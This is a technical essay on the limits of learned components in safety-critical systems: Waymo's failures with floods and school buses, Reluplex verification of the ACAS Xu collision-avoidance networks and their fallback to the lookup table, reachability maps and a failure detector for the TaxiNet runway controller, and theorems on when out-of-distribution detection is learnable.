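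Whether these cars were inside their ODD depends on how precisely it was defined. A freeway can be within the limits while a closed lane on it is outside them. To detect that it has left its ODD, a car has to recognize cones, barriers or deep water, using largely the same perception software that the check is supposed to keep within its limits. An aircraft can check its speed and altitude with separate instruments.

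Floods and closed lanes are presumably rarer in the training data than school buses, so an OOD detector might have flagged them. But an alarm alone may not be enough. The cars in the flood recall could slow down before entering the water, which suggests that the software detected something ahead but did not treat it as a reason to stop.

People can respond to a known failure by narrowing the ODD. In November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles ordered Waymo off the state's freeways, citing an "imminent hazard" after encounters with construction zones on Highway 101 (KTVU, *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'*, 2026). The order also excludes open freeway that the cars may handle well. The Austin school district had asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while school buses were running, but Waymo refused, according to the district.

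### Average safety and located failure

Waymo argues that its overall safety record is a better measure of competence than a list of incidents. *Waymo to issue software recall over how robotaxis behave around school buses* quotes Peña as saying that Waymo's cars have "twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers". He also says that the cars perform better than people around school buses, and that human drivers in Austin committed more than 10,000 school bus violations a year.

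The argument has some merit. No one has mapped where human drivers are competent either, and governments license them anyway. If Waymo's figure is right, replacing human drivers with its cars on the same roads would prevent many injuries, even after counting every failure described above. A city deciding whether to allow robotaxis should consider that total. But the figure comes from Waymo itself, and it depends on comparing the cars with people who drive on similar roads in similar conditions.

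On 23 January 2026, a child ran into the road from behind a double-parked car near her school in Santa Monica, California, and a Waymo car hit her, causing minor injuries. Waymo said that the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact, whereas its peer-reviewed model predicted that an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) also reports that NHTSA is examining how the cars are meant to behave near schools at drop-off time. Waymo's model compares responses to a child who has already appeared, so it does not show whether a careful driver would have approached more slowly.

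A low average crash rate can hide a serious weakness in a rare situation. Suppose human drivers cause 12 injury crashes per ten million miles in every situation, while a robotaxi fleet causes 120 near stopped school buses, ten times the human rate, and 0.88 everywhere else. If the fleet drives 0.1% of its miles near stopped school buses, those miles add only 0.12 to its average. The average is then about 1, one-twelfth of the human rate.

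Crash rates also leave out failures that don't end in a crash. The 12 citations in the school bus recall and the blocked intersections in San Francisco do not raise an injury count. An average over several years also combines many software releases, some from before a fault appeared and some from after its repair.

Waymo and the Austin school district have not published enough data to compare Waymo's cars with human drivers. Waymo's cars had received about two dozen violations by January 2026. Human drivers committed far more, but they also encountered far more buses. A fair comparison would divide each group's violations by the number of stopped school buses it encountered, separately for each release of Waymo's software.

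## Two aircraft networks, one with five inputs and one with a camera

Engineers can sometimes map a network's competence region in advance instead of inferring it from accidents. This is easiest when the network has few inputs and the correct outputs are already known, as with ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. TaxiNet, a network that helps steer an aircraft along a runway from camera images, meets neither condition, and researchers have instead mapped the positions from which the aircraft will leave the runway.

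### Five numbers and five advisories

ACAS Xu advises a drone whether to turn to avoid another aircraft, called the intruder. Its designers modelled how encounters develop, calculated a score for each possible action in each situation, and stored the scores in a lookup table. The table takes up more than 2 gigabytes according to *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), and 4 gigabytes according to slides by Pagetti (2023). Certified aircraft computers have little memory, so researchers trained neural networks to reproduce the table in about 3 megabytes.

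Each network receives five numbers:

- the distance to the intruder
- the direction of the intruder, relative to the drone's heading
- the intruder's heading, relative to the drone's
- the drone's speed
- the intruder's speed

The system chooses among 45 such networks according to the previous advisory (five options) and the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation (nine values). The chosen network scores each of five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. A weak turn is 1.5° per second and a strong turn is 3°. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

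*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) points out that an incorrect advisory could turn an aircraft towards the intruder. The table supplies the right answer here, whereas someone has to decide it for a weld photograph or a street scene. Engineers can therefore define the competence region as the inputs on which the network gives the same advisory as the table.

### Proving a property over a box of inputs

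Developers of an earlier version tested it in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but a network could still fail between the tested points. Katz and colleagues therefore wrote Reluplex, a solver that can check every point in a box, meaning every input whose five numbers each lie within a given range.

The solver takes advantage of the network's simple structure. Each of its 300 hidden nodes computes a weighted sum of the values from the layer before and replaces it with zero if it is negative. If the sign of every sum were fixed, the network would be a set of linear equations, which standard methods can handle. But 300 nodes allow 2³⁰⁰ combinations of signs, about 2 × 10⁹⁰, so the solver cannot try them all.

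To prove a property, engineers have the solver search the box for an input that violates it. The solver starts from a guess that may break some of the network's rules, then repairs one broken rule at a time. Katz and colleagues demonstrate this on a tiny network with one input, x, and two hidden nodes, which compute max(0, x) and max(0, −x). The network outputs their sum. Suppose the question is whether some x between 0 and 1 gives an output of at least 0.5.

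1. The solver sets every value to 0. The output is too low, so it raises the output to 0.5.
2. The output must equal the sum of the hidden nodes, so the solver raises the first node to 0.5.
3. That node can only be 0.5 if its own input is 0.5, so the solver sets x to 0.5.
4. The second node now receives −0.5 and gives 0, as it should. Every rule holds, and the solver returns x = 0.5 as an example.

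Now suppose we ask whether the output can exceed 1 for any x between 0 and 1. In that range, the second node receives zero or a negative number, so it always gives 0, and the first node gives at most 1. From these bounds, the solver can prove that the output never exceeds 1 for any of the infinitely many values in the range.

In larger networks, the solver sometimes has to split the problem, assuming first that a node's sum is positive and then that it is negative. It does this only after repairing the same node five times. Katz and colleagues found that splitting on about 10% of the nodes was often enough for the bounds to determine the signs of all the other nodes' sums.

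They checked ten properties, each on the networks to which it applied.

| Property | Networks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Distant and much slower intruder: the score for clear of conflict stays below a set limit | 45 | Held for 41, no answer in time for 4 |
| Same encounters: clear of conflict never has the worst score | 36 | Held for 1, counterexamples for 35 |
| Intruder close ahead and approaching: never clear of conflict | 42 | Held for all |
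| Intruder close ahead and flying away more slowly: never clear of conflict | 42 | Held for all |
| Intruder near and approaching from the left: strong right | 1 | Held |
| Intruder nearby, previous advisory weak right: strong left | 1 | Held |
| Distant intruder: clear of conflict (two versions) | 1 each | Held for both |
| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | No answer in time |
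| Large vertical separation, previous advisory weak left: clear of conflict or weak left | 1 | Counterexample |

Katz and colleagues judged the 35 counterexamples to the second property acceptable, because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory and may continue a turn even when the intruder is far away. The second property was therefore a poor description of correct behaviour. The counterexample to the last property was a real error, because the network's advisory differed from the table's. Simulations had already shown the same discrepancy, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

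Most of these boxes are small. The box for an approaching intruder close ahead covers distances between 1,500 and 1,800 feet, directions within a few degrees of head-on, and high speeds for both aircraft. It fills about one part in 40 million of the input space. The property about strong turns covered the whole input space of its network, and the solver couldn't prove or disprove it. Later solvers are much faster. Katz and colleagues also used rounded arithmetic for speed, which they acknowledge doesn't give a strict guarantee.

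The solver can also measure how far the inputs can move from a given point before the advisory changes. Katz and colleagues tested five arbitrary points. At three of them, even the largest change they allowed did not alter the advisory, while at the other two, a change half that size did. The margin therefore has to be computed separately for each point, whereas a wing has a single critical angle of attack. A small margin is not necessarily a fault, since the table's own advisories also change from one point to the next.

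Each proof concerns a single advisory, but a drone follows a series of them. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) examines the closed loop, in which every turn changes the network's next input. In one encounter, the advisory changes from "clear of conflict" to "weak left" when the intruder is about 35,400 feet away. A second later, the drone has turned by 1.5°, the intruder is about 460 feet closer, and the network computes its next advisory. The analysis found the compressed system unsafe. Proving hand-chosen properties of single advisories had not established that the aircraft would stay apart.

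### Falling back to the table

*Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* (Damour et al., 2021) compares the network with the table across the whole input space instead of checking selected properties. It divides the space into boxes whose corners are the table's grid points. A network passes in a box if every advisory it can give there matches the table's advisory for at least one corner. If the table gives strong left at every corner, the network must give strong left throughout the box. If the table gives strong left at some corners and weak left at others, the network may give either. The table gives the same advisory at every corner in 87% of the boxes.

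In flight, a simple check finds the box that contains the current input. If the network passed in that box, the system uses the network. If it failed, the system uses the relevant extract of the table, which it keeps in memory. This check is a monitor that looks up a result the engineers proved beforehand, so it doesn't have to estimate whether an input is unfamiliar or an output is likely to be wrong.

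The full input space has about 37 million boxes. Damour and colleagues reduced this to 304,000 by fixing the speeds of the two aircraft at 438 and 414 feet per second and considering only aircraft that have already lost vertical separation. A fast approximate method took about 15 minutes to prove agreement in many boxes. Exact solvers then took between 48 and 63 hours for the rest, depending on the network.

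For one of Damour and colleagues' own networks, the list of failed boxes takes up 4.1 kilobytes at 24 bytes per box, so the network failed in about 170 boxes, or 0.06% of the total. The networks from the study by Katz and colleagues failed in roughly 40,000 boxes, or 13%. Damour and colleagues trained and evaluated their networks on the entire table. Engineers usually avoid testing on the training data because a model can memorize its examples and then fail on new ones. Here memorizing was the goal, since the table already covered the situations the networks would encounter, so an out-of-distribution (OOD) detector would have had little to detect.

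The networks agreed with the table least often at short range, where a collision is most likely. At very short range, however, the table's scores for the different advisories are almost equal, so by that measure the second-best advisory is only slightly worse than the best.

Of all the systems described so far, this design comes closest to giving a learned component a flight envelope. Instruments can measure the coordinates, engineers know the boundary, and a trusted fallback is available outside it. The proof still has gaps. Damour and colleagues chose the two speeds because they are the worst case "most of the time", which leaves some encounters unproven. Letting the speeds vary would multiply the number of boxes by 121, and at the same rate the exact solvers would need eight to ten months. An error in the measured distance could also make the system check the wrong box. Agreement with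 the table does not guarantee safety either, because no advisory can keep two aircraft apart if they are already too close to turn away.

### Conditions the network cannot see

Even a complete map of the five inputs would omit conditions that affect whether an advisory works. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* covers some of these conditions in an operational design domain (ODD) for PYCASX, an open-source system with separate networks for horizontal and vertical advisories. PYCASX was inspired by ACAS Xu and a related system for crewed aircraft.

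For comparison, Werner and colleagues' framework reproduces an earlier ODD for ACAS Xu. That ODD consists of six ranges, one for each of the five inputs and one for the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Their own ODD for the horizontal network adds conditions that the network does not receive as inputs, such as the aircraft being able to turn at 3° per second or faster.

Suppose an aircraft can turn at only 2° per second and receives the advisory "strong left". After 20 seconds it has turned 40° instead of the expected 60°, and it may pass too close to the intruder. The network's advisory matches the table, and all five inputs are within their ranges, so a monitor using only those inputs can't detect the problem, as with the hot air in the take-off example. If the ODD includes the turn rate, engineers can exclude unsuitable aircraft before installing the system.

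Some of the other entries are hard to meet in practice. The ODD requires satellite positions without error and, following earlier research, a pilot reaction time of zero, which no human pilot can achieve. If two aircraft approach each other head-on at the speeds Damour and colleagues used, a five-second delay brings them almost 4,300 feet closer. Werner and colleagues also criticize the older ODD for omitting the distribution of each parameter, which EASA requires. They leave most distributions blank in their own tables, explaining that developers can add them only after collecting the data.

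### Steering by camera

TaxiNet uses images from a camera on the right wing of a Cessna 208B to estimate how far the aircraft is from the runway's centreline and how far its heading differs from the runway's direction. A simple steering formula uses the two estimates to turn the aircraft back towards the centreline. Chakraborty and Bansal (2022), in *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, studied the network in X-Plane, a flight simulator that can draw the camera's view from any position.

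Each image has 360 by 200 pixels in three colours, or 216,000 numbers. Boxes would be of little use in this space, because the brightness of a single pixel means nothing by itself and almost every combination of values is visual noise that no camera would record. There is also no table of right answers for all possible images.

Chakraborty and Bansal instead used three coordinates for the aircraft's position: its distance from the centreline, its distance along the runway, and its heading. If the runway, light and weather stay the same, each position produces one image, each image produces one steering command, and each command determines where the aircraft goes next. They could therefore search over starting positions, rather than images, for those that lead the aircraft off the runway.

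### Working backwards from the runway's edge

The method is called reachability analysis. The set of starting positions that lead to failure is called the backward reachable tube. The calculation has five steps.

1. The researchers lay a grid over the three coordinates, with 101 values for each. It covers up to 11 metres either side of the centreline, a 150-metre stretch of runway, and headings up to 28° either way. This gives about 1.03 million positions.
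2. At each position, the simulator draws the camera's view, TaxiNet makes its two estimates, and the steering formula turns them into a command.
3. They calculate the margin at each position, which is 10 metres minus the distance from the centreline. A margin of zero or less counts as leaving the runway.
4. They find the smallest margin that the aircraft will have at any time from each position onwards. To do this they work backwards from the end of the period. At each moment, the smallest future margin is either the margin now or the smallest one that follows from the next position, whichever is lower.
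5. Every position whose smallest margin is zero or less belongs to the tube. The images from those positions are the ones that lead to failure.

In mathematical terms, the fourth step computes a value V for each position x and time t:

V(x, t) = min(margin at x, V(x′, t + Δt))

Here x′ is the position the aircraft reaches after a short time Δt. As Δt approaches zero, this rule becomes a differential equation, the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman variational inequality, which standard software solves on the grid.

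Suppose the aircraft is 8 metres to the right of the centreline, pointing 20° outwards and moving at its constant speed of 5 metres per second. TaxiNet's estimates are so poor that the aircraft continues straight ahead. It drifts outwards at 5 × sin 20°, or 1.7 metres per second. Its margin is 2 metres at first, 0.3 metres after one second and −1.4 metres after two. The starting position is therefore in the tube, although the aircraft is still 2 metres inside the runway edge.

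An aircraft pointing sharply outwards near the edge may leave the runway even with perfect information, so not every such failure is due to the network. Chakraborty and Bansal repeated the calculation for an ideal network that always gives the exact position. Its tube lay entirely inside TaxiNet's, so they could attribute the difference to the camera network. Many of the additional failures occurred when the aircraft was near the edge of the runway and pointing away from the centreline, where the camera captures little of the runway and TaxiNet's estimates are poor.

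The map is less certain than the proofs for ACAS Xu because the researchers did not examine the images between neighbouring grid points, which are 22 centimetres apart across the runway and 1.5 metres apart along it. Adding a fourth coordinate with 101 values would raise the number of images to 104 million.

### When a wrong estimate matters

Limiting the error of TaxiNet's estimates is not a reliable way to define its competence region. *Detecting and Mitigating System-Level Anomalies of Vision-Based Controllers* (Gupta, Chakraborty and Bansal, 2023) compared this approach with the tube. The aircraft stayed on the runway at some positions where the estimates were far off, and left it at others where they were nearly right. Raising or lowering the error limit did not solve this problem.

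The steering formula helps explain why. It sets the rate of turn to tan(−0.74p − 0.44θ), where p is the estimated distance from the centreline in metres and θ is the estimated heading error in degrees. If TaxiNet always estimates the aircraft's position 3 metres too far to the left, an aircraft that is 6 metres to the right of the centreline and parallel to the runway will still steer left. It will turn less sharply than it should and settle about 3 metres from the centreline, but the error does no harm.

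Suppose the aircraft is 9 metres to the right and pointing 15° outwards, and the formula takes the angle in degrees and gives a result in radians per second. With correct estimates, the aircraft would drift out to about 9.9 metres before turning back. With the same 3-metre error, it would turn too slowly and cross the 10-metre limit after about 1.3 seconds. A limit on the error alone is therefore not enough, because whether an estimate is good enough also depends on where the aircraft is and what it does next.

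A failure detector trained on labels that mark every large error as bad will stop the aircraft unnecessarily in some places and give no warning in others. When a system acts on its own estimates, as the aircraft and a robot arm do, engineers may care more about failed tasks than about wrong outputs.

### A failure detector trained on the map

The tube cannot serve as a monitor by itself because using it would require the aircraft's exact position, and an aircraft with that information would not need TaxiNet. Gupta and colleagues therefore used the tube to label images, then trained a second network to recognize the dangerous ones.

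They computed twelve tubes, one for each combination of three runways, two times of day (9 a.m. and 9 p.m.) and two sky conditions (clear and overcast). For each tube they drew 20,000 random positions, rendered the images, and automatically labelled each image according to whether its position lay in the tube, for a total of 240,000 images. An image classifier that had already learned general visual features needed about an hour of further training on one graphics card.

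The researchers tested the detector at 5 p.m., a time that was absent from its training data, and added two new airports.

| Runway | In the training data? | Recall, clear / overcast | Accuracy, clear / overcast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant County, Washington | Yes, at other times | 91.5% / 92.2% | 95.9% / 97.0% |
| Atlanta | Yes, at other times | 97.4% / 95.9% | 98.2% / 98.0% |
| Eielson, Alaska | Yes, at other times | 93.2% / 93.7% | 97.7% / 98.0% |
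| Newark | No | 96.3% / 94.2% | 96.3% / 96.7% |
| San Francisco | No | 90.3% / 90.6% | 89.7% / 90.6% |

Accuracy here is the share of all images that the detector judged correctly, so it averages the detector's success on dangerous images and on safe ones. Gupta and colleagues do not report false-alarm rates, but the figures for San Francisco under a clear sky imply one. Accuracy there was slightly lower than recall, so the detector must have rejected more than 10% of the safe images. It also missed almost 10% of the dangerous ones.

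Gupta and colleagues also tried an ensemble, a common monitor based on uncertainty. They trained five versions of TaxiNet from different random starting weights and treated an image as dangerous if the five estimates varied too much. The ensemble missed failures in one region, where all five networks agreed on the wrong answer, and raised false alarms near the middle of the map, where the networks disagreed although the aircraft was safe. The researchers conclude that their detector is better, but they show the comparison as maps and don't report the ensemble's recall or accuracy. A different limit on the variation might have given better results, but it could not have caught the errors on which all five networks agreed.

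When the detector rejects an image, the fallback reduces the aircraft's speed by 0.01 metres per second. The aircraft stops if the rejections continue, and TaxiNet resumes normal control if they end. On one test case at Grant County, the fallback shrank the tube by a little under a third, from 25.75% of the mapped positions to 18.24%. These percentages are not failure rates in service, because they give an aircraft near the edge pointing 28° outwards the same weight as one on the centreline, and the first should be much rarer.

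Part of the improvement may also come from how the researchers measured it. With the detector running, the system processes 25 images per second. If it rejects every one, the aircraft slows by 0.25 metres per second each second, so it needs 20 seconds and 50 metres to stop. Gupta and colleagues computed their tubes over only eight seconds. If they used the same period for the fallback, some aircraft may have counted as safe because they had not yet reached the edge. Braking harder would prevent more failures but make each false alarm more disruptive.

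### The runways and weather that were simulated

*Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2024) compares tubes for different times of day and finds that TaxiNet performs better at night, which suggests that its ODD should not be restricted to daylight. In bright light, TaxiNet can confuse painted runway markings with the centreline. The aircraft's evening shadow on the runway has little effect. Gupta and colleagues found that when the aircraft is near the edge of the runway at night, the runway lights help TaxiNet estimate its position. Their detector learned to accept images at night that it rejected by day.

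The researchers found this only because they had simulated both conditions. Each tube applies to one combination of runway, time and weather, and a new combination requires another million images. Fog or snow could enlarge the tube or change its shape, and the existing maps would not show this. The simulator's images may also differ from a real camera's in ways that affect the network.

The detector extends the maps to new conditions, but it also has a training distribution and a competence region. One test runway had yellow lines, which were absent from the three training runways. These lines caused TaxiNet failures that the detector handled poorly. The detector also made mistakes near the border of the tube, where two images can look almost identical even though only one leads off the runway.

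Gupta and colleagues also trained TaxiNet further on images from the tube. In early results at Grant County, the tube shrank, and the aircraft stayed on the runway from at least one position where it had failed before. But the retrained network steers differently, so the old tube no longer applies. Engineers would have to recompute the tubes and check whether the detector still recognizes the remaining failures.

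## Theorems on when unfamiliar inputs can be detected

The failure detector for TaxiNet learned from images labelled dangerous or safe, but developers of an out-of-distribution (OOD) detector usually have examples only of the inputs it should accept. Theorists have shown that such examples are not enough in general, however many the developers collect. Detection becomes possible when the developers can assume something about how unfamiliar inputs differ from familiar ones, but examples of familiar inputs alone can't confirm that assumption.

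### Learning from familiar examples alone

*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) extends their 2022 conference paper. In their set-up, familiar inputs come from the training distribution and each has one of K labels. Unfamiliar inputs come from another distribution and have none of those labels. An algorithm receives n labelled familiar examples and no unfamiliar ones, and produces a classifier h that should label every familiar input correctly and reject every unfamiliar one.

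In use, a share α of the inputs is unfamiliar, and the algorithm never learns what α is. The risk of a classifier is the average cost of its errors. If every error costs 1, the risk is simply the error rate:

R(h) = (1 − α) × R_in(h) + α × R_out(h)

Here R_in is the error rate on familiar inputs and R_out is the share of unfamiliar inputs that the classifier accepts. If α is 0.1, a classifier that errs on 5% of familiar inputs and accepts 20% of unfamiliar ones has a risk of 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.065.

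A pair of distributions, one familiar and one unfamiliar, is called a domain. The algorithm knows which domains are possible but not which one it faces. OOD detection is learnable if some algorithm A satisfies the following condition for every possible domain:

average of [R(A(S)) − inf R(h)] ≤ ε(n), where ε(n) → 0 as n grows

S is the set of n training examples, and inf R(h) is the lowest risk that any available classifier can approach. The algorithm's risk must converge to this value as n grows, and a single bound on the difference must hold for all possible domains.

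Ordinary supervised learning, where the test inputs come from the training distribution, can meet this standard for every distribution at once if the classifiers have a finite VC dimension. The VC dimension is the largest number of points that the classifiers can divide into two groups in every possible way. Classifiers that accept all numbers above some threshold have a VC dimension of 1, because they can accept or reject any single number but cannot accept the lower of two numbers and reject the higher.

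Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection must be learned without examples of unfamiliar inputs, whereas supervised learning has examples of every class. *Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning* (2026) describes the simplest version of OOD detection, in which the only answers are "familiar" and "unfamiliar", as learning from positive examples alone.

### When familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap

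The support of a distribution is the part of input space in which it can produce examples. If the supports of the familiar and unfamiliar distributions overlap, an input in the overlap could come from either one.

In a simple example, inputs are single numbers, with familiar ones spread evenly between 0 and 1 and unfamiliar ones between 0.5 and 1.5. A sensible detector accepts everything below 0.5 and rejects everything above 1. That leaves the overlap from 0.5 to 1, which contains half of the familiar inputs and half of the unfamiliar ones.

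- Accepting the overlap lets half of the unfamiliar numbers through, for a risk of 0.5α.
- Rejecting the overlap turns away half of the familiar numbers, for a risk of 0.5(1 − α).

If α is 0.1, accepting the overlap gives a risk of 0.05 and rejecting it gives a risk of 0.45. If α is 0.9, the risks are reversed. The training data contain only familiar numbers, so they look the same in both cases. Rejecting half of the overlap gives a risk of 0.25 whatever α is, five times the best achievable risk when α is 0.1. More training data would not help, and neither would knowing exactly where unfamiliar numbers occur.

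Fang and colleagues turn this obstacle into a condition that every learnable problem must meet. The best achievable risk on the mixture has to equal the weighted sum of the best achievable risks on its two parts:

inf R(h) = (1 − α) × inf R_in(h) + α × inf R_out(h)

In the example, accepting everything reduces R_in to 0 and rejecting everything reduces R_out to 0, so the right side is 0. The left side is the smaller of 0.5α and 0.5(1 − α). The condition fails because no single classifier is best on both parts.

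Fang and colleagues use this condition to prove that OOD detection is not learnable if every domain is possible, except in the trivial case where all available classifiers accept and reject the same inputs. For neural networks with a single familiar class, OOD detection is unlearnable if familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap in even one possible domain.

The take-off function has this problem in an extreme form, because take-offs on a hot day and a cold day can give it exactly the same input.

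Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) point out in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* that some overlapping problems become learnable if developers know α in advance. But learnable only means that the algorithm approaches the best achievable risk, which may be poor. When α is 0.1 in the example, the best detector accepts every number in the overlap, which includes half of all unfamiliar numbers.

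Scoring detectors by AUROC removes the dependence on the unknown α, but overlap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs remains a problem. Suppose familiar inputs take the values A, B, C and D equally often, and unfamiliar inputs are either always A or always B. A detector that ranks A as the most suspicious scores 0.875 if the unfamiliar inputs are A, but at most 0.625 if they are B. One that ranks A and B as equally suspicious, and above C and D, scores 0.75 in both cases. The training data contain no information about which case holds, so no algorithm can approach 0.875 in both.

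Overlap also affects the common design in which a monitor accepts or rejects each input and a separate model classifies the accepted ones. Garov and Chaudhuri give an example in which 40 of every 100 inputs are unfamiliar, 30 belong to class 1 and 30 to class 2, and all three kinds look alike. A monitor that accepts any input more likely to be familiar than unfamiliar will accept everything, because 60 of every 100 are familiar. The model can then classify only by chance, so the system makes 70 errors, on the 40 unfamiliar inputs and half of the familiar ones. Rejecting everything would produce only 60 errors. The better monitor also takes into account how often the model will be right. If the supports do not overlap, developers can safely design the monitor and the model separately.

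### A gap too narrow to notice

Detecting unfamiliar inputs can remain unlearnable even when they do not overlap with familiar ones. Fang and colleagues prove this for any set of classifiers that has a finite VC dimension and can accept infinitely many inputs, provided that for each input, at least one classifier in the set rejects it. Ordinary neural networks meet these mild requirements.

Garov and Chaudhuri extend the result to all classifiers. A simplified version of their argument again uses familiar numbers between 0 and 1. In one domain, the familiar numbers cover the whole interval, and every unfamiliar number is 2. In another, the familiar numbers leave a tiny gap in the interval, and every unfamiliar number is a single point y in that gap. The supports do not overlap in either domain.

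If the gap is 0.00001 wide, 1,000 numbers drawn from the whole interval will all miss it about 99% of the time. The training data therefore look almost the same in both domains, so the algorithm must accept y with about the same probability in both. Let p be the chance that it accepts a typical point in the interval, and let α be 0.1.

- If y is unfamiliar, the algorithm accepts it with chance p, for a risk of 0.1p.
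- If there is no gap, the algorithm rejects a share 1 − p of the familiar numbers, for a risk of at least 0.9(1 − p).

Raising p increases one risk and lowers the other. Both are 0.09 at p = 0.9, so no algorithm can guarantee a risk below 0.09. Accepting every input, which amounts to having no detector, has a risk of only 0.10. In general, the lower limit is α(1 − α). Collecting more data doesn't remove this limit, because the gap can always be narrower.

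The same construction disproves a conjecture from the 2022 paper by Fang and colleagues. They proposed that OOD detection is learnable if the available classifiers are simple enough for ordinary supervised learning and, for each domain, one of them is nearly optimal on both familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Garov and Chaudhuri use classifiers that each accept the whole interval except for one point. This class of classifiers has VC dimension 1, since it can reject any one point in the interval but never two. If y is the unfamiliar point, the classifier that leaves out y is perfect. A supervised algorithm would find that classifier after one example labelled "unfamiliar", but an algorithm with only familiar examples cannot.

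### Conditions that make detection learnable

Fang and colleagues also identify conditions under which detection is learnable. One applies to fully connected networks, in which every node receives values from every node in the previous layer. When the supports do not overlap, a sufficiently large network of this kind can learn OOD detection if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite.

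Finiteness helps because the algorithm can accept the inputs that appeared in its training data and reject all others. It will never accept an unfamiliar input, and with enough data, the training set will contain nearly every familiar input that occurs at all often.

Every digital camera meets this condition, but the guarantee may require more examples than anyone could collect. A colour image of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels, with 256 levels for each of its three million numbers, can take about 10^7,200,000 forms. A related theorem, for a single familiar class, requires the available classifiers to include almost every possible way of dividing the inputs, which is an argument for large networks.

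When the familiar data can come from only finitely many distributions, OOD detection is learnable if and only if the classifiers meet a compatibility condition. For each possible familiar distribution and any margin, however small, a single classifier must come within that margin of the lowest risk both on the familiar inputs and on every unfamiliar distribution that could accompany them. The overlap example does not meet this condition.

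The algorithm can use its training data to identify which familiar distribution it faces, then choose the matching classifier. Fang and colleagues argue that this fits common practice, because researchers train on a limited number of datasets. But common practice fits the theorem only loosely, because the theorem requires a finite list of possible distributions, known in advance, and a dataset is a sample from a distribution that nobody has specified. A factory with three known camera types can still produce images from more than three distributions, because lamps age and lenses gather dust.

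Fang and colleagues show that detection is also learnable when the density of an equal mixture of familiar and unfamiliar inputs stays between two fixed positive limits over a region of finite size. The set of available classifiers must also include a perfect one and must not be too complex. Under these conditions, unfamiliar inputs cannot all fall in a tiny gap, so an algorithm that rejects as much of the region as its training data allow will accept few of them.

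### Fixed and open-ended amounts of data

Garov and Chaudhuri distinguish two kinds of guarantee. OOD detection is uniformly learnable if developers can calculate in advance a number of examples, N(ε, δ), that is enough for every possible domain. With that many examples, the probability that the risk is within ε of the best achievable must be at least 1 − δ. For example, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01 allow an excess risk of up to 5 percentage points, with at most a 1% chance of exceeding it.

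Detection is non-uniformly learnable if an algorithm can always reach the same standard eventually, but the number of examples it needs depends on the distribution, with no limit that holds for all domains. The algorithm keeps drawing examples until it has enough.

*Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2026) questions whether the corresponding notion is useful in supervised learning. A team budgeting for data collection would prefer to know in advance how many examples it needs. This concern is weaker here because Garov and Chaudhuri require the algorithm to detect when it has enough data. An algorithm that never accepts an unfamiliar input can test itself on new familiar examples and stop once it accepts nearly all of them.

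Their results are as follows. "No" means that no algorithm can succeed if every domain that fits the assumption is possible.

| Assumption | Learnable with an open-ended amount of data? | Learnable with an amount fixed in advance? |
|---|---|---|
| The supports do not overlap | No | No |
| The supports are more than a known distance τ apart | Yes | Yes, if the familiar support has a known maximum size |
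| The supports do not overlap, and one of the two densities is smooth to a known degree | Yes | Yes, if the familiar support has a known maximum size |
| The supports do not overlap, and the familiar support is convex | No, in two or more dimensions | No, in two or more dimensions |
| The supports do not overlap, the familiar support is convex, and the familiar distribution has a density | Yes | No, in two or more dimensions, even with a known maximum size |

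If the only assumption is that the supports do not overlap, every algorithm fails on the narrow gap. Letting the algorithm choose when to stop doesn't help, because for any number of examples, a gap can be narrow enough that they all miss it.

If familiar and unfamiliar inputs are known to be at least a distance τ apart, an algorithm can safely accept everything within τ of a training example. The number of examples it needs depends on how far the familiar inputs spread, so a fixed number is enough only if their support has a known maximum size.

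Smoothness here means Hölder continuity, which limits the change in density over a distance d to at most C × d^γ, for known constants C and γ. If the unfamiliar density is smooth, it has to rise gradually from zero at the edge of the familiar support, so few unfamiliar inputs lie close to familiar ones. If the familiar density is smooth, it has to fall gradually towards zero near any unfamiliar input. It can't contain a sharp, narrow gap, and a large enough sample will show where it is low.

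A support is convex if it contains every point on the line between any two of its points. An algorithm can then accept everything between its training examples, which on a plane is the smallest convex polygon that encloses them. This works well on a line but can fail in two dimensions. Suppose the support is a disc and 99% of the familiar inputs lie exactly on its edge. The polygon touches the edge only at training examples, so however many examples the algorithm draws, new inputs on the edge will almost always fall outside the polygon.

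If the familiar distribution also has a density, the edge has zero probability, and the polygon eventually covers almost all familiar inputs. But most of the probability can still lie in a ring just inside the edge. The thinner the ring, the more corners the polygon needs, so no fixed number of examples is enough for every ring.

All the positive results follow from one cautious rule or a variation of it. The algorithm accepts an input only if no domain that could have produced its training data could also produce that input as an unfamiliar one. This rule never accepts an unfamiliar input, but it may reject too many familiar ones.

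### No free lunch

Garov and Chaudhuri also prove a version of the "no free lunch" theorem for out-of-distribution detection. In supervised learning, the theorem is that no algorithm can learn every possible concept from a fixed amount of data. They apply the VC dimension to domains instead of classifiers, so that it is the largest number of points that the possible domains can divide into familiar and unfamiliar in every way. If this number is unbounded and probability can be distributed freely within each support, out-of-distribution detection is not uniformly learnable.

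The proof relies on the algorithm having too little data. Suppose it receives 100 examples. The proof then uses 300 points, of which a random 200 are familiar and equally likely, and the other 100 are unfamiliar and equally likely. The algorithm has seen at most 100 of the familiar points. At least 200 points remain, including all 100 unfamiliar ones, and the algorithm has no way to tell which of them are familiar.

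- If it accepts the remaining points, it accepts every unfamiliar input, for a risk of α.
- If it rejects them, it rejects at least half of the familiar inputs, for a risk of at least (1 − α)/2.

The lower limit on the guaranteed risk is the smaller of these two numbers. If α is one third or less, the limit is α, so no detector can guarantee a lower risk than accepting everything. Doubling the training data doesn't help, because the same argument then applies to 600 points.

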